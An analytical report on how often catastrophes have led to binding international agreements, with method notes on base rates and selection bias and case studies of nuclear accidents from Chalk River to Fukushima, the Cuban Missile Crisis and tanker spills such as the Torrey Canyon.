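# How often catastrophes have produced binding international agreements

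## What counts as a catastrophe, a binding agreement and a link between them

Governments have written many of their treaties on nuclear safety, oil pollution, epidemics and war in the years after something went badly wrong. In a much-cited example, states adopted two binding conventions within five months of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986. Such cases encourage a common belief that disasters make states agree. The belief has also entered AI policy, according to The Option Space, an online publication on the geopolitics of artificial intelligence. Many AI policy specialists expect that a "warning shot", an event that makes a larger future danger plain without being that disaster itself, could push governments to coordinate.

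Counting how often catastrophes have produced binding agreements requires a definition of each and a rule for deciding when one led to the other. Each of these choices can change the answer considerably. A catastrophe here is a disaster or crisis that harmed or plainly threatened people or assets in more than one state, or that exposed a danger other states shared. A reactor accident whose fallout never crossed a border therefore counts if other states also run reactors.

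### The vocabulary of treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as quoted by SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' environment programme, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. Conventions, pacts, covenants and charters are therefore all treaties. One has to read a document, not just its name, to know whether it is binding. The United Nations lists declarations and memoranda of understanding among the terms for binding instruments, but the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) notes that states often choose the word "declaration" because they do not want to create duties.

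Some binding instruments build on an older one. A protocol is usually an additional treaty, attached to an earlier one, that states join separately. An amendment changes the text of an existing treaty. Regulations, such as the International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO), are rules that an international organization's members adopt under a power in its founding treaty. Some amendments take effect by tacit acceptance, which means they bind every party that does not object by a set date. This is much faster than waiting for each government to act.

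Soft law covers the guidelines, declarations, codes and standards that states adopt without any legal duty to follow them. It includes the declarations of the 2023 summit on AI at Bletchley Park in Britain, which The Option Space traces to the alarm and excitement over ChatGPT. Soft law can later become binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding when it was adopted, but the Samoa Ombudsman notes that its provisions have since become binding as customary law (the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as a duty). Because this change can take decades and rarely has a clear date, the count still codes a text as soft law even if it later gains legal force.

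A treaty becomes binding in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, says this establishes the treaty's "form and content". Each state then consents to be bound, usually by ratification. Acceptance, approval and accession have the same legal effect, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The treaty enters into force on a date set by its provisions, often some time after a fixed number of states have ratified it, and from then on binds only the states that consented.

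Years can pass between these stages, and sometimes the last one never comes. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but put off an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that come from them. The agreement cannot enter into force without that annex, and governments were still arguing over it in November 2026, according to Newsbeast's *Ο Έμπολα υπογραμμίζει την επείγουσα ανάγκη για μια συνθήκη για τις πανδημίες*, a Greek news report. The dates of adoption and entry into force are also easy to confuse. The Option Space says the Vienna Convention entered into force in 1969, but states adopted it that year and it took effect in 1980.

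The main tally counts an agreement as a success once states adopt it. Adoption is when states agree, and its date is closest to the event that may have prompted them, whereas ratification depends on parliamentary schedules. The tally will therefore include some agreements that do not yet bind any state, or that bind only states that had little to change.

### Four outcomes and the test for a link

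Each event receives one of four codes, according to the strongest result that one can trace to it:

- **New treaty:** states adopted a treaty, or a protocol that stands as an instrument of its own.
- **Binding amendment:** states changed an existing treaty or set of regulations, and the change creates legal duties.
- **Soft law:** states adopted a text that asks for something and obliges nobody.
- **No agreement:** states adopted nothing together, whatever they did at home.

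An event that produced both a treaty and a set of guidelines counts as a new treaty. The first two codes together make up the binding agreements, but they are kept separate because people disagree about the second. For example, the SARS epidemic of 2003 led to a revision of the International Health Regulations in 2005. The Option Space accurately treats this as a change within an existing framework, not a new treaty. But the revision created new duties for states, so under these codes SARS led to a binding agreement. Readers who think that only new treaties matter can exclude the second code.

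European Union legislation does not count as an international agreement, and neither does purely national law, though both are worth noting where they were the main response. EU legislation is excluded because the EU has a legislature, and its institutions can bind a member government that has been outvoted. No comparable body exists for the world as a whole. The amendments to the EU's AI Act after the release of ChatGPT are law in 27 countries, but they are little evidence of whether states without a common parliament would reach an agreement.

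Treaties and disasters are both common enough that one will often follow the other by chance. Before an agreement counts for an event, the tracing test therefore requires a statement that the event prompted it, either in the agreement's text or drafting record, from the body that adopted it, or in an independent history. The test is fairly lenient, because diplomats like to mention recent tragedies in preambles and can easily do so. Passing it shows that people with some knowledge of the matter drew the connection, but not that the agreement would have failed without the disaster, which is harder to establish and needs other evidence.

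States must also have adopted the agreement within ten years of the event. Later agreements appear in a note but not in the main tally. The ten-year limit is a judgement. It allows for slow negotiations, such as those on the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took nine years, from 1973 to 1982. With a much longer window, almost any treaty could be linked to some disaster.

The choice of starting event can determine whether an agreement falls inside the window. For example, chemists first proposed in 1974 that industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and states adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The protocol falls inside the window if the starting event is the discovery of the hole, but not if it is the 1974 hypothesis.

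Several events sometimes prompt a single treaty. In the main count, each of those events is a success, since each helped to prompt the treaty. As a check, a second count includes only one of them as a success. If three of 20 oil spills together prompted one treaty and the other 17 prompted none, the main count would give a success rate of 15% (three in 20) and the second would give 5% (one in 20). The first figure measures how often a spill contributed to a treaty, and the second comes closer to measuring how many treaties a given number of spills will produce.

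### Two shares that are easy to confuse

The share of treaties that followed a disaster doesn't show how often disasters lead to treaties. Suppose that 80 disasters occurred in some field over a given period, and that eight of the field's ten most famous treaties from that period each resulted from a different disaster. Then 80% of those treaties followed a disaster, but only 10% of the disasters led to a treaty.

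Both shares are correct. The 80% is the share of treaties that followed a disaster, and the 10% is the share of disasters that were followed by a treaty. To estimate what to expect from the next disaster, one needs the 10%, which is the base rate (the share of all comparable events that had a given result). The 80% barely limits what the base rate could be. With exactly the same treaties, the base rate would be 100% if there had been only eight disasters and 1% if there had been 800, so it cannot be worked out from the treaties alone.

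Choosing cases because a treaty followed, known as selection on the outcome, produces this confusion without anyone noticing, and it need not be deliberate. The Option Space chose its historical cases, among them Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, because they are well documented and discrete, because writers on AI governance often refer to them, and because they differ in how much cooperation followed. That is a sensible way to look for conditions that make agreements more likely, and the post gives no success rate. It leaves other cases for future work, such as acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. But textbooks tend to leave out disasters that didn't change international law, so a set of often-cited cases will probably contain too many successes, even if whoever assembled it took care to include some failures.

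A famous oil spill can be much smaller than an obscure one. The *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989, must be among the best-known spills in history, but at 37,000 tonnes it ranks 36th by volume in *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*, published by ITOPF, an organization that advises shipowners and their insurers on spills at sea. The *ABT Summer* ranks second. It lost 260,000 tonnes, seven times as much, some 700 nautical miles off Angola in 1991, but few people listing spills from memory would think of it.

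### Where the events come from

The remedy is to take the events, wherever possible, from a list compiled for a purpose other than studying treaties. Such lists exist for nuclear accidents, tanker spills, epidemics and wars, and rougher ones exist for airliners and satellites, though all of them have faults.

Nuclear accidents count as catastrophes here if they rate level 5 or higher on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run with the OECD's nuclear agency since 1990. According to the IAEA's *INES* leaflet, the scale has seven levels, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Level 5 is an "accident with wider consequences", such as severe damage to a reactor core or several deaths from radiation. The leaflet places Windscale (1957), Three Mile Island (1979) and Goiânia (1987) at level 5,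 Kyshtym (1957) at level 6 and Chernobyl at level 7. A chart from Japan's Ministry of the Environment adds Chalk River (1952) at level 5 and Fukushima (2011) at level 7. Six of these seven events happened before the scale existed.

The IAEA did not design the scale for this use. Participation is voluntary, and the IAEA's *The INES Scale* explains that each state decides "whether, when and how" to publish a rating, that the rating method has changed over the years, and that comparisons between countries can mislead. Coverage is also uneven. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found an INES score for 74% of the Western European events in its data, but only 26% of the Asian events and 20% of the North American ones. The IAEA-supported public website shows only events that states reported in the past 12 months, as the European Nuclear Society notes.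 Unofficial lists include more events. The activist wiki Nuclear Heritage Network's *International Nuclear Event Scale* rates both a 1977 meltdown at Beloyarsk and a 1982 meltdown at Chernobyl's unit 1 at level 5. Adding two events would matter because the domain has only seven, each worth about 14 percentage points.

ITOPF ranks the 20 largest tanker spills since 1967, from the *Atlantic Empress* at 287,000 tonnes down to the *Katina P* at 67,000. The ranking excludes acts of war, and ITOPF warns that the underlying reports may be incomplete. Volume is also an imperfect measure of harm. Several of the largest spills happened so far out that the oil never reached a coast, and the *Sanchi*, ninth on the list, carried a light oil that did less damage than some crude spills. Because the ranking begins with the *Torrey Canyon*, the famous wreck of 1967, it also keeps a little of the bias toward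 famous cases that it should remove.

WHO's declared health emergencies fit the definition of a catastrophe more closely than any other list, because risk to other states is one of the conditions for declaring one. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that on 17 May 2026 the Director-General found that an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo met the criteria because it was extraordinary, endangered other countries through international spread, and required a coordinated response. Laboratories had confirmed ten cases by then, two of them in Uganda, so an outbreak does not have to be large to be declared an emergency.

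There have been nine such declarations, beginning with swine flu in 2009. WHO gained the power to declare an emergency through the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, which followed SARS. The list therefore omits SARS, one of the clearest cases of an epidemic that changed international law, and this lowers the success rate for epidemics. Officials can also choose not to declare an emergency. During the Ebola epidemic in Congo's Kivu region, WHO's expert committee advised against a declaration three times before recommending one in July 2019.

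The count includes a civil airliner only if a state's weapons destroyed it on an international flight, because the legal question is what a state may do to foreign passengers. It excludes bombs on board and rebel attacks on domestic flights, such as the one that destroyed a Sudan Airways aircraft carrying 60 people in 1986.

No single list matches that description. Carrier Management (2014) reports a count by the consultancy Flightglobal Ascend of 19 live-fire attacks since 1967, which killed more than 700 people, but the count includes attacks by both rebels and states. It also dates the last attack before July 2014 to January 1999. DW's *History*, a news summary of civilian aircraft lost to missiles, includes a later case, the airliner that a stray Ukrainian missile brought down over the Black Sea in 2001, killing all 78 people on board. Ascend may not have classed an accident during an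 exercise as an attack. Either way, which events are listed depends on how the compiler defines "attack".

For space, the measure is the number of pieces of debris that a satellite break-up left in orbit, counting only those large enough for ground stations to track. For wars, it is the ranking by deaths in the Correlates of War data. These data include only combatant deaths, so a war that mostly killed civilians ranks lower than it would by total deaths.

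Finance, cyberattacks and chemical disasters have no list of this kind, so the choice of events relies on judgement. Anyone picking the ten worst financial crises already knows which ones led to new rules, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. The results from these domains are therefore less trustworthy than the others, and checking whether the overall share changes without them would be useful.

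### What could bias the count

This report excludes earthquakes and storms. The question is whether a disaster makes states accept limits on their own conduct or that of their companies, so the danger has to come at least partly from something people do. States can't prevent earthquakes or storms by treaty, and can agree only on warnings, building standards and relief. Epidemics are natural too, but they are included because their spread depends on whether governments report them and how they handle travel and trade. Including earthquakes and storms would sharply lower the share of disasters that led to binding agreements, because deadly ones are frequent and few of them prompt a treaty.

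The size threshold has a similar effect. A lower threshold adds many small events that probably led to no binding agreement, while a very high one leaves only a few very large events. Whether an event near the threshold is included can depend on how its size is measured. Windscale is at level 5 on the official scale, but Physics Today gives it 4.6 on a continuous measure of magnitude, which would put it just below the threshold.

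Recent catastrophes have had less time to produce an agreement, so "no agreement" is a weaker finding for them than for a tanker that sank in 1976. The Ebola emergency of May 2026 was still in force on 18 November, with more than 11,300 cases and 5,500 deaths, according to Anews' *WHO says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains public health emergency* (2026). Its ten-year window stays open until 2036.

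Near-misses are probably the largest gap. A reactor that almost melted down or a missile crew that almost fired may expose the same danger as a disaster, but most such episodes never reach a public list. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues assembled about 900 civil nuclear events in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* because no open and comprehensive record existed, but even their collection can include only events that somebody recorded. If ten recorded accidents led to three agreements, while 20 equally alarming near-misses went unrecorded and led to none, the apparent success rate would be 30%, but counting the near-misses would lower it to 10%. Well-known near-misses, especially the Cuban Missile Crisis, are famous partly because of the agreements that followed, so including them without the forgotten ones would inflate the rate further.

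## Nuclear accidents and the Cuban Missile Crisis

Chernobyl is one of seven nuclear accidents rated level 5 or higher. Three of the others happened in the 1950s, and none of those three is known to have led to a treaty.

In December 1952, a research reactor at Chalk River in Canada overheated, which wrecked its core and flooded the basement with radioactive water. No international nuclear body existed then. States approved the IAEA's founding statute in October 1956, but Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* traces it to President Eisenhower's speech at the United Nations in December 1953, and to much wider hopes and fears about atomic energy. The statute therefore doesn't count as an agreement produced by the accident.

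In September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium works near Kyshtym in the Urals. The Soviet government kept the explosion secret, and other governments could hardly negotiate over an accident that most of them had not heard of. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled biologist, brought it to wide attention in 1976, and the Soviet government confirmed it only in 1989.

Less than two weeks after Kyshtym, a fire broke out at Windscale, in north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British weapons. The authorities poured away milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Britain published a summary of the inquiry but withheld the full report for 30 years. Two treaties on compensation for nuclear damage followed in 1960 and 1963, well within the ten-year window. The usual explanation is that suppliers and insurers feared unlimited claims from the new power industry,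 so this report does not attribute the treaties to Windscale. That classification would change if the drafting record of either treaty turned out to cite the fire.

### Three Mile Island and the voluntary guidelines

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Almost no radiation escaped and nobody was physically injured, but about 140,000 people left the area. Other governments sent observers and asked for the American reports. According to The Option Space, these governments treated the accident as a lesson and did not press for new agreements, because it revealed failures that the United States could fix on its own.

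The Three Mile Island accident did change the IAEA's work. Fischer records that the agency's head, Sigvard Eklund, convened safety experts, who recommended, among other things, that it arrange emergency assistance. From 1982 the IAEA sent teams to review plant safety at governments' invitation. It also published two sets of guidelines, one on helping a state after an accident (January 1984) and one on warning neighbours and sharing information (January 1985). According to *The IAEA Emergency Response System*, an account of the agency's emergency work, Three Mile Island prompted it to issue such guidelines.

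The guidelines were not binding. The United States had proposed something stronger in 1981, but its delegate later recalled that other countries were not ready for conventions on the subject. In 1963 four Nordic countries had signed an emergency assistance agreement with the IAEA, which circulated model agreements in 1967 in the hope that others would do the same. No others had by 1986, although several European neighbours had made arrangements among themselves. *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia*, a 1986 article by the IAEA officials Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh, attributes this partly to a feeling that guidance is good to have but will probably never be needed, so it is set aside.

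Three Mile Island is therefore coded as soft law. This coding is slightly generous, because experts from 19 states wrote the second set of guidelines but the states never formally adopted it.

### Chernobyl, from Forsmark to Vienna

On 28 April 1986, two days after the Chernobyl explosion, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure, when fallout was already spreading across Europe. Western governments complained that the Soviet Union had not warned them, but no general treaty had required it to.

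Australia began pressing for agreements on notification and assistance in early May. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power, so the state responsible for the disaster also favoured new rules. A week later the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for experts to draft two agreements. Collins and colleagues report that the Board told them to take the existing guidelines into account.

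Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August to work on drafts by IAEA staff. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records their last session. Most delegations wanted to require states to report every nuclear accident, including those involving weapons. The American expert said that until the day before, his instructions had been to oppose even an implicit mention of weapons activities. The compromise was a new article under which states "may" report accidents that the mandatory duty did not cover. India's expert said the result had "congenital defects", but he did not block it.

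The IAEA's members held a special session on 24–26 September and adopted both conventions by consensus. Fifty states signed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The Convention on Early Notification needed the consent of only three states and entered into force on 27 October. The Convention on Assistance followed in February 1987.

Neither preamble mentions Chernobyl, but the link is clear from the drafting record, where one delegate after another cited the accident as the reason for the work. Luxembourg's expert, for example, said Chernobyl had shown how dangerous it was to have no fixed mechanism for cooperation.

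### What the two conventions require

The Early Notification Convention requires a state that has a nuclear accident to tell the IAEA and any state that may be physically affected "forthwith" what happened, when and where. It must then give those states the information they need to protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the amount and height of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken or planned. The duty covers both civil and military reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities and transport of nuclear fuel.

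The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The convention sets no numerical threshold for this, and the government that has had the accident is the first to judge whether it qualifies. The Dutch expert objected to this and proposed that any accident serious enough to trigger a large emergency response outside the plant should count, but other states did not accept the change. The duty also excludes weapons accidents, though all five nuclear-weapon states of the time promised to report them voluntarily.

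The convention might not have produced an earlier warning in April 1986. The head of the Soviet delegation maintained that the delay came from a failure to grasp the scale of the accident and to see that contamination would cross the border. A government that makes that mistake has no duty to notify until it realizes its error, and a government that knew of the danger could falsely claim to have made the same mistake.

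The Assistance Convention is weaker still. A state that receives a request for help must promptly say whether it can provide any, but it can refuse. States must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could make available. Most of the remaining text covers practical arrangements. The state receiving help directs the operation on its territory and normally pays for the help unless the provider offers it free. Foreign teams receive legal immunities, although a state can opt out of that part when it joins.

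Neither convention requires anyone to run a reactor safely or to compensate a neighbour. West European governments estimated their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to consider paying, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary. States did not substantially revise the rules on nuclear liability until 1997, one year after the ten-year window closed.

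### How much came from the guidelines

The experts could finish in four weeks partly because much of the text already existed. The test for when to notify is nearly copied from the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), under which an event was reportable if a release had crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The list of information to send, including weather data, is also largely the same, as are the round-the-clock contact points and the protection of confidential information.

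The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* likewise already gave the receiving state overall control, made it responsible for the costs, and protected foreign teams from lawsuits. They also left every state free to refuse help.

The treaty's main changes to the guidelines were to replace "should" with "shall", apply the rules among all parties rather than only neighbours who chose to use them, and make the IAEA a channel for warnings. It also left out some useful material. The guidelines had tied notification to the alarm levels in a plant's own emergency plan, which would have left less room for judgement than the treaty does, and had recommended joint planning and exercises across borders. Iran asked for the treaty to mention advance planning, and the United States opposed this.

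The main tally counts Three Mile Island as producing only soft law, because seven years passed without a treaty and the drafting record presents the 1986 conventions as a response to Chernobyl. Three Mile Island clearly helped, however, since it supplied most of a treaty's wording, and the conventions fall inside its ten-year window.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The 1986 conventions apply after an accident. Preventing accidents requires rules on how states build and run their reactors, and governments have resisted making such rules binding for decades. The IAEA's Board decided in 1974 that the agency's new safety codes would be recommendations. In 1976 it replaced routine safety inspections of the projects it assisted with advisory visits that needed the host's consent. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, said the agency would consider mandatory minimum standards,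 but its members again rejected the idea.

States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have nuclear safety laws and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, must assess its plants before and during operation, and must prepare for emergencies. If an existing plant cannot be made safe enough, the state should shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs when choosing the date.

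These duties are general. Fischer reports that the drafters left out detailed codes for fear of "petrification", meaning that a treaty would freeze technical standards that ought to keep changing. The worry is reasonable, and it also suited governments that did not want binding standards anyway.

The convention relies on peer review for enforcement. At least every three years, each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, the other parties read it and send written questions, and officials discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The process includes no plant inspections, and the convention sets no penalty for a bad or missing report. A government risks at most embarrassment in front of other regulators, mostly behind closed doors. Nearly every country with nuclear power plants has joined (Hibbs, 2015), but fewer probably would have if the convention demanded much more.

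### Goiânia and Fukushima

In September 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radioactive caesium source from an abandoned clinic and sold it for scrap. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. The harm stayed inside Brazil, but many other countries had similar sources in hospitals and factories. The IAEA first issued a code of conduct on radioactive sources in 2000. Goiânia is coded as no agreement because the code is voluntary and came after the ten-year window.

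The Fukushima accident suggests that severity alone does not produce treaties. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, three reactors melted down and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. The accident has the same top rating as Chernobyl. Governments again turned to the IAEA, and in September 2011 they endorsed its Action Plan, which was not binding. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, had suggested that international experts check one reactor in ten, chosen at random, but the final plan only encouraged states to invite reviewers.

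Switzerland then tried to amend the 1994 convention. In December 2013 it proposed requiring states to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. The contentious part was a requirement to upgrade existing plants in pursuit of the same goals. In spring 2014, two thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal.

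The United States, Russia and Canada opposed the amendment. Dahl reported in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that Washington was lobbying other governments, saying it wanted better safety but saw no need to change the treaty. Cost was a concern, and Hibbs says countries with older reactors, above all the United States, worried that they would have to close plants. According to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015), opponents also argued that the amendment would stall in national parliaments. This argument had some force because an amendment needed ratification by three quarters of the parties, and even then it would have bound only those that had ratified it.

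European governments tentatively supported the Swiss. EU members risked less by doing so, because a directive the EU adopted in July 2014 already bound them to similar goals. The directive is the strongest new law covering several countries to result from the Fukushima accident, but it does not count here because it is EU legislation.

The one-day conference met on 9 February 2015. The IAEA (2015) reported that its president, Rafael Grossi, offered a declaration instead once it was clear that the amendment could not win consensus. The parties adopted this Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety unanimously. It contains the main Swiss ideas as principles, but its call for upgrades at existing plants is limited to those that are reasonably practicable. States also agreed to discuss the principles in their peer reviews, so the declaration has some practical effect.

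Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the outcome a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide in his agency's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". The second statement is the relevant one for this count because the Swiss had asked for a legal duty and did not get it.

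The two level 7 accidents also led to different demands. In 1986 governments had to promise to send a warning, which requires almost nothing of them until there is an accident. The Swiss amendment could have meant expensive work on dozens of ageing reactors whose owners were confident they were safe.

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine in March 2022, creating a danger the 1994 convention was not written to address. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already restricted attacks on nuclear power stations. The IAEA stationed staff at the plant and drew up principles for protecting it, one of which is that nobody should fire from it or at it. These principles are not a treaty, and states had adopted no new binding agreement on the subject by the end of 2024. The occupation had not caused an accident of level 5 or higher by then, so it is not on the event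 list.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the two countries came close to war. The crisis is not included in the count because it was a near-miss, but two agreements followed it within ten months.

The hotline agreement of June 1963, which provided for a direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow, is closely linked to the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to transmit, translate and decode, so either side might have acted on stale information. The two governments called the agreement a memorandum of understanding, but it created real obligations. At disarmament talks in April 1962, before the crisis, the United States had already suggested rapid communications between heads of government.

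In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but underground tests remained legal. Fischer describes the treaty as the first common ground the two superpowers found in nuclear arms control after the crisis, which is enough to pass the tracing test. But pressure for a ban had been building since before the crisis. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing the next month. Thousands of scientists later signed a petition against tests, and parents worried about radioactive strontium in milk.

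Formal test-ban talks began in 1958 and repeatedly stalled over inspections, which were needed mainly to detect underground explosions. On 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty that avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. The 1963 treaty also left them out. Its preamble refers to ending "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances" and does not mention Cuba.

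The crisis probably helped make both leaders willing to settle for an agreement they could have had earlier. The 1954 test arguably contributed to the treaty too, and since it came nine years and five months before the treaty, it would just fit the ten-year window. It isn't on the event list because the INES scale does not cover weapons tests.

### The outcomes

Of the seven accidents, only Chernobyl led to a binding agreement, a success rate of 14%. Also crediting Three Mile Island with the 1986 conventions would raise the rate to 29%.

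| Event | INES level | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalk River, 1952 | 5 | None traced | No agreement |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 6 | None traced; kept secret for decades | No agreement |
| Windscale, 1957 | 5 | None traced | No agreement |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | IAEA guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Soft law |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | Early Notification and Assistance Conventions, 1986 | New treaty |
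| Goiânia, 1987 | 5 | None within ten years; voluntary code from 2000 | No agreement |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | Action Plan, 2011; Vienna Declaration, 2015 | Soft law |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 (near-miss, not counted) | Not rated | Hotline agreement and Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | New treaty |

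## Tanker spills

In July 1979 the *Atlantic Empress* collided with another tanker off Tobago, causing the largest spill in ITOPF's table. No convention is known to have resulted from that spill or from the next two largest, those of the *ABT Summer* and the *Castillo de Bellver*. The *Exxon Valdez* spill, which ranks 36th, led to a new treaty and changed how shipyards build tankers.

### The Torrey Canyon and the gaps in the law

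On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, carrying about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil to Wales, struck a reef between Land's End and the Scilly Isles. A Bermudian company owned the ship, which flew the Liberian flag, had an Italian crew and was on charter to BP. *Ships that Changed the Law* (Rares, 2017) recounts that the Royal Navy sprayed the slick with toxic detergents and that British aircraft bombed the wreck ten days after the grounding. Oil fouled 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy.

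The reef lay outside British territorial waters, and no treaty specified what a coastal state could do to a foreign ship there. Suing the owners was also difficult, because a court needed the company or one of its ships within its jurisdiction, and the *Torrey Canyon* had sunk. In July 1967 a sister ship, the *Lake Palourde*, entered Singapore harbour, and a British government lawyer had it arrested. French lawyers later chased the same ship in a launch but had to give up at the three-mile limit. France had it arrested in Rotterdam a year later.

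Claimants in England also had to prove fault. In an earlier case, a tanker's master had discharged 400 tons of oil to save his ship and crew. The oil covered a town's foreshore, but the town lost its claim in the House of Lords because it had not proved negligence. Even when a claim succeeded, shipowners could limit their liability. For the *Torrey Canyon*'s owners, the limit was about £1.75 million, roughly a quarter of what Britain and France were seeking. The two governments settled for £3 million in November 1969.

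Britain had meanwhile asked for new rules from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, then known as IMCO. Reuters (1967) reported that officials from 16 nations attended a special session in May 1967. The agency set up a legal committee, and the next year its assembly called a conference. This was almost certainly a response to the Torrey Canyon spill, since the resolution was titled *Convening of a Conference on "Torrey Canyon" Matters* (IMO, 1968).

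The conference met in Brussels in November 1969 and adopted two conventions. One lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas after an accident that threatens its coast with oil. According to IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, the state must consult the ship's flag state and owners, do no more than is necessary, and pay for any damage it causes by going further.

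The other, the Civil Liability Convention, makes the shipowner pay for oil damage without proof of fault, which was the most disputed point. Rares quotes a report summarizing the objections of some national associations of maritime lawyers, who argued that such liability was foreign to the law of the sea and that oil, unlike nuclear material, was not dangerous enough to justify it. Their objections failed, but owners kept a cap on their liability. Some delegates thought the cap too low, as IMO's *Liability and compensation* notes, so states adopted another convention in 1971 to create a fund paid for by oil importers.

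### How victims of a spill are paid

States replaced both compensation conventions with stronger versions in 1992. The *Explanatory Note* (2025) from IOPC Funds, the body that runs the compensation funds, describes three layers of compensation.

The shipowner pays first and is liable even without fault, except in a few cases such as war, a grave natural disaster or sabotage by someone else. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil (crude and other heavy oils that do not evaporate quickly) must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Ships registered in countries outside the convention also need a certificate of insurance to enter a member's ports, so owners cannot avoid the rule just by registering elsewhere.

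The 1992 Fund pays when the owner's money is insufficient or unavailable. Its income comes from companies and other bodies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. After the *Marine Honour* spilled oil in Singapore in 2024, the fund levied £30 million, about two pence for each tonne received. A third layer, the Supplementary Fund, is optional.

The limits are in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.33 in March 2025. Suppose a tanker of 50,000 gross tons causes $600 million of damage. The owner's limit is 4.51 million SDR plus 631 SDR for each ton above 5,000, or about $44 million. The 1992 Fund adds about $226 million, bringing the total to its ceiling of 203 million SDR, or $270 million. If the affected state belongs to the Supplementary Fund, which has a ceiling of 750 million SDR, or $997 million, that fund covers the remaining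 $330 million. Otherwise, the claimants share the $270 million.

By March 2025, 145 states had joined the 1992 liability convention and 122 the 1992 Fund, but only 33 had joined the Supplementary Fund, which had never paid for a spill. The United States has joined none of the three and has its own system. The 1992 Fund handles many claims. After the *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in 2023, the fund and the ship's insurer assessed 38,930 claims and had paid 34,063 of them by November 2025, according to IOPC Funds (2025).

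### Why MARPOL stalled

The 1969 and 1971 conventions mostly deal with what happens after a spill. MARPOL, which states adopted in November 1973, is meant to prevent pollution from ships. IMO's *MARPOL* (1998), an official history, credits the *Torrey Canyon* with starting the chain of events that led to the convention.

The wreck drew attention to oil pollution from ships, most of which came from sources other than accidents. Crews routinely washed out cargo tanks and pumped the oily water overboard. By one estimate, accidents accounted for only 257,000 of the 1.5 million tonnes of oil (17%) that entered the sea from ships in 1979. MARPOL limited routine discharges and required new tankers above 70,000 deadweight tonnes (a measure of carrying capacity) to keep ballast water out of their cargo tanks. States with large fleets at first opposed the ballast rule, but they could accept it at little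 immediate cost because the world already had enough tankers for another decade. The conference rejected an American proposal to require double bottoms.

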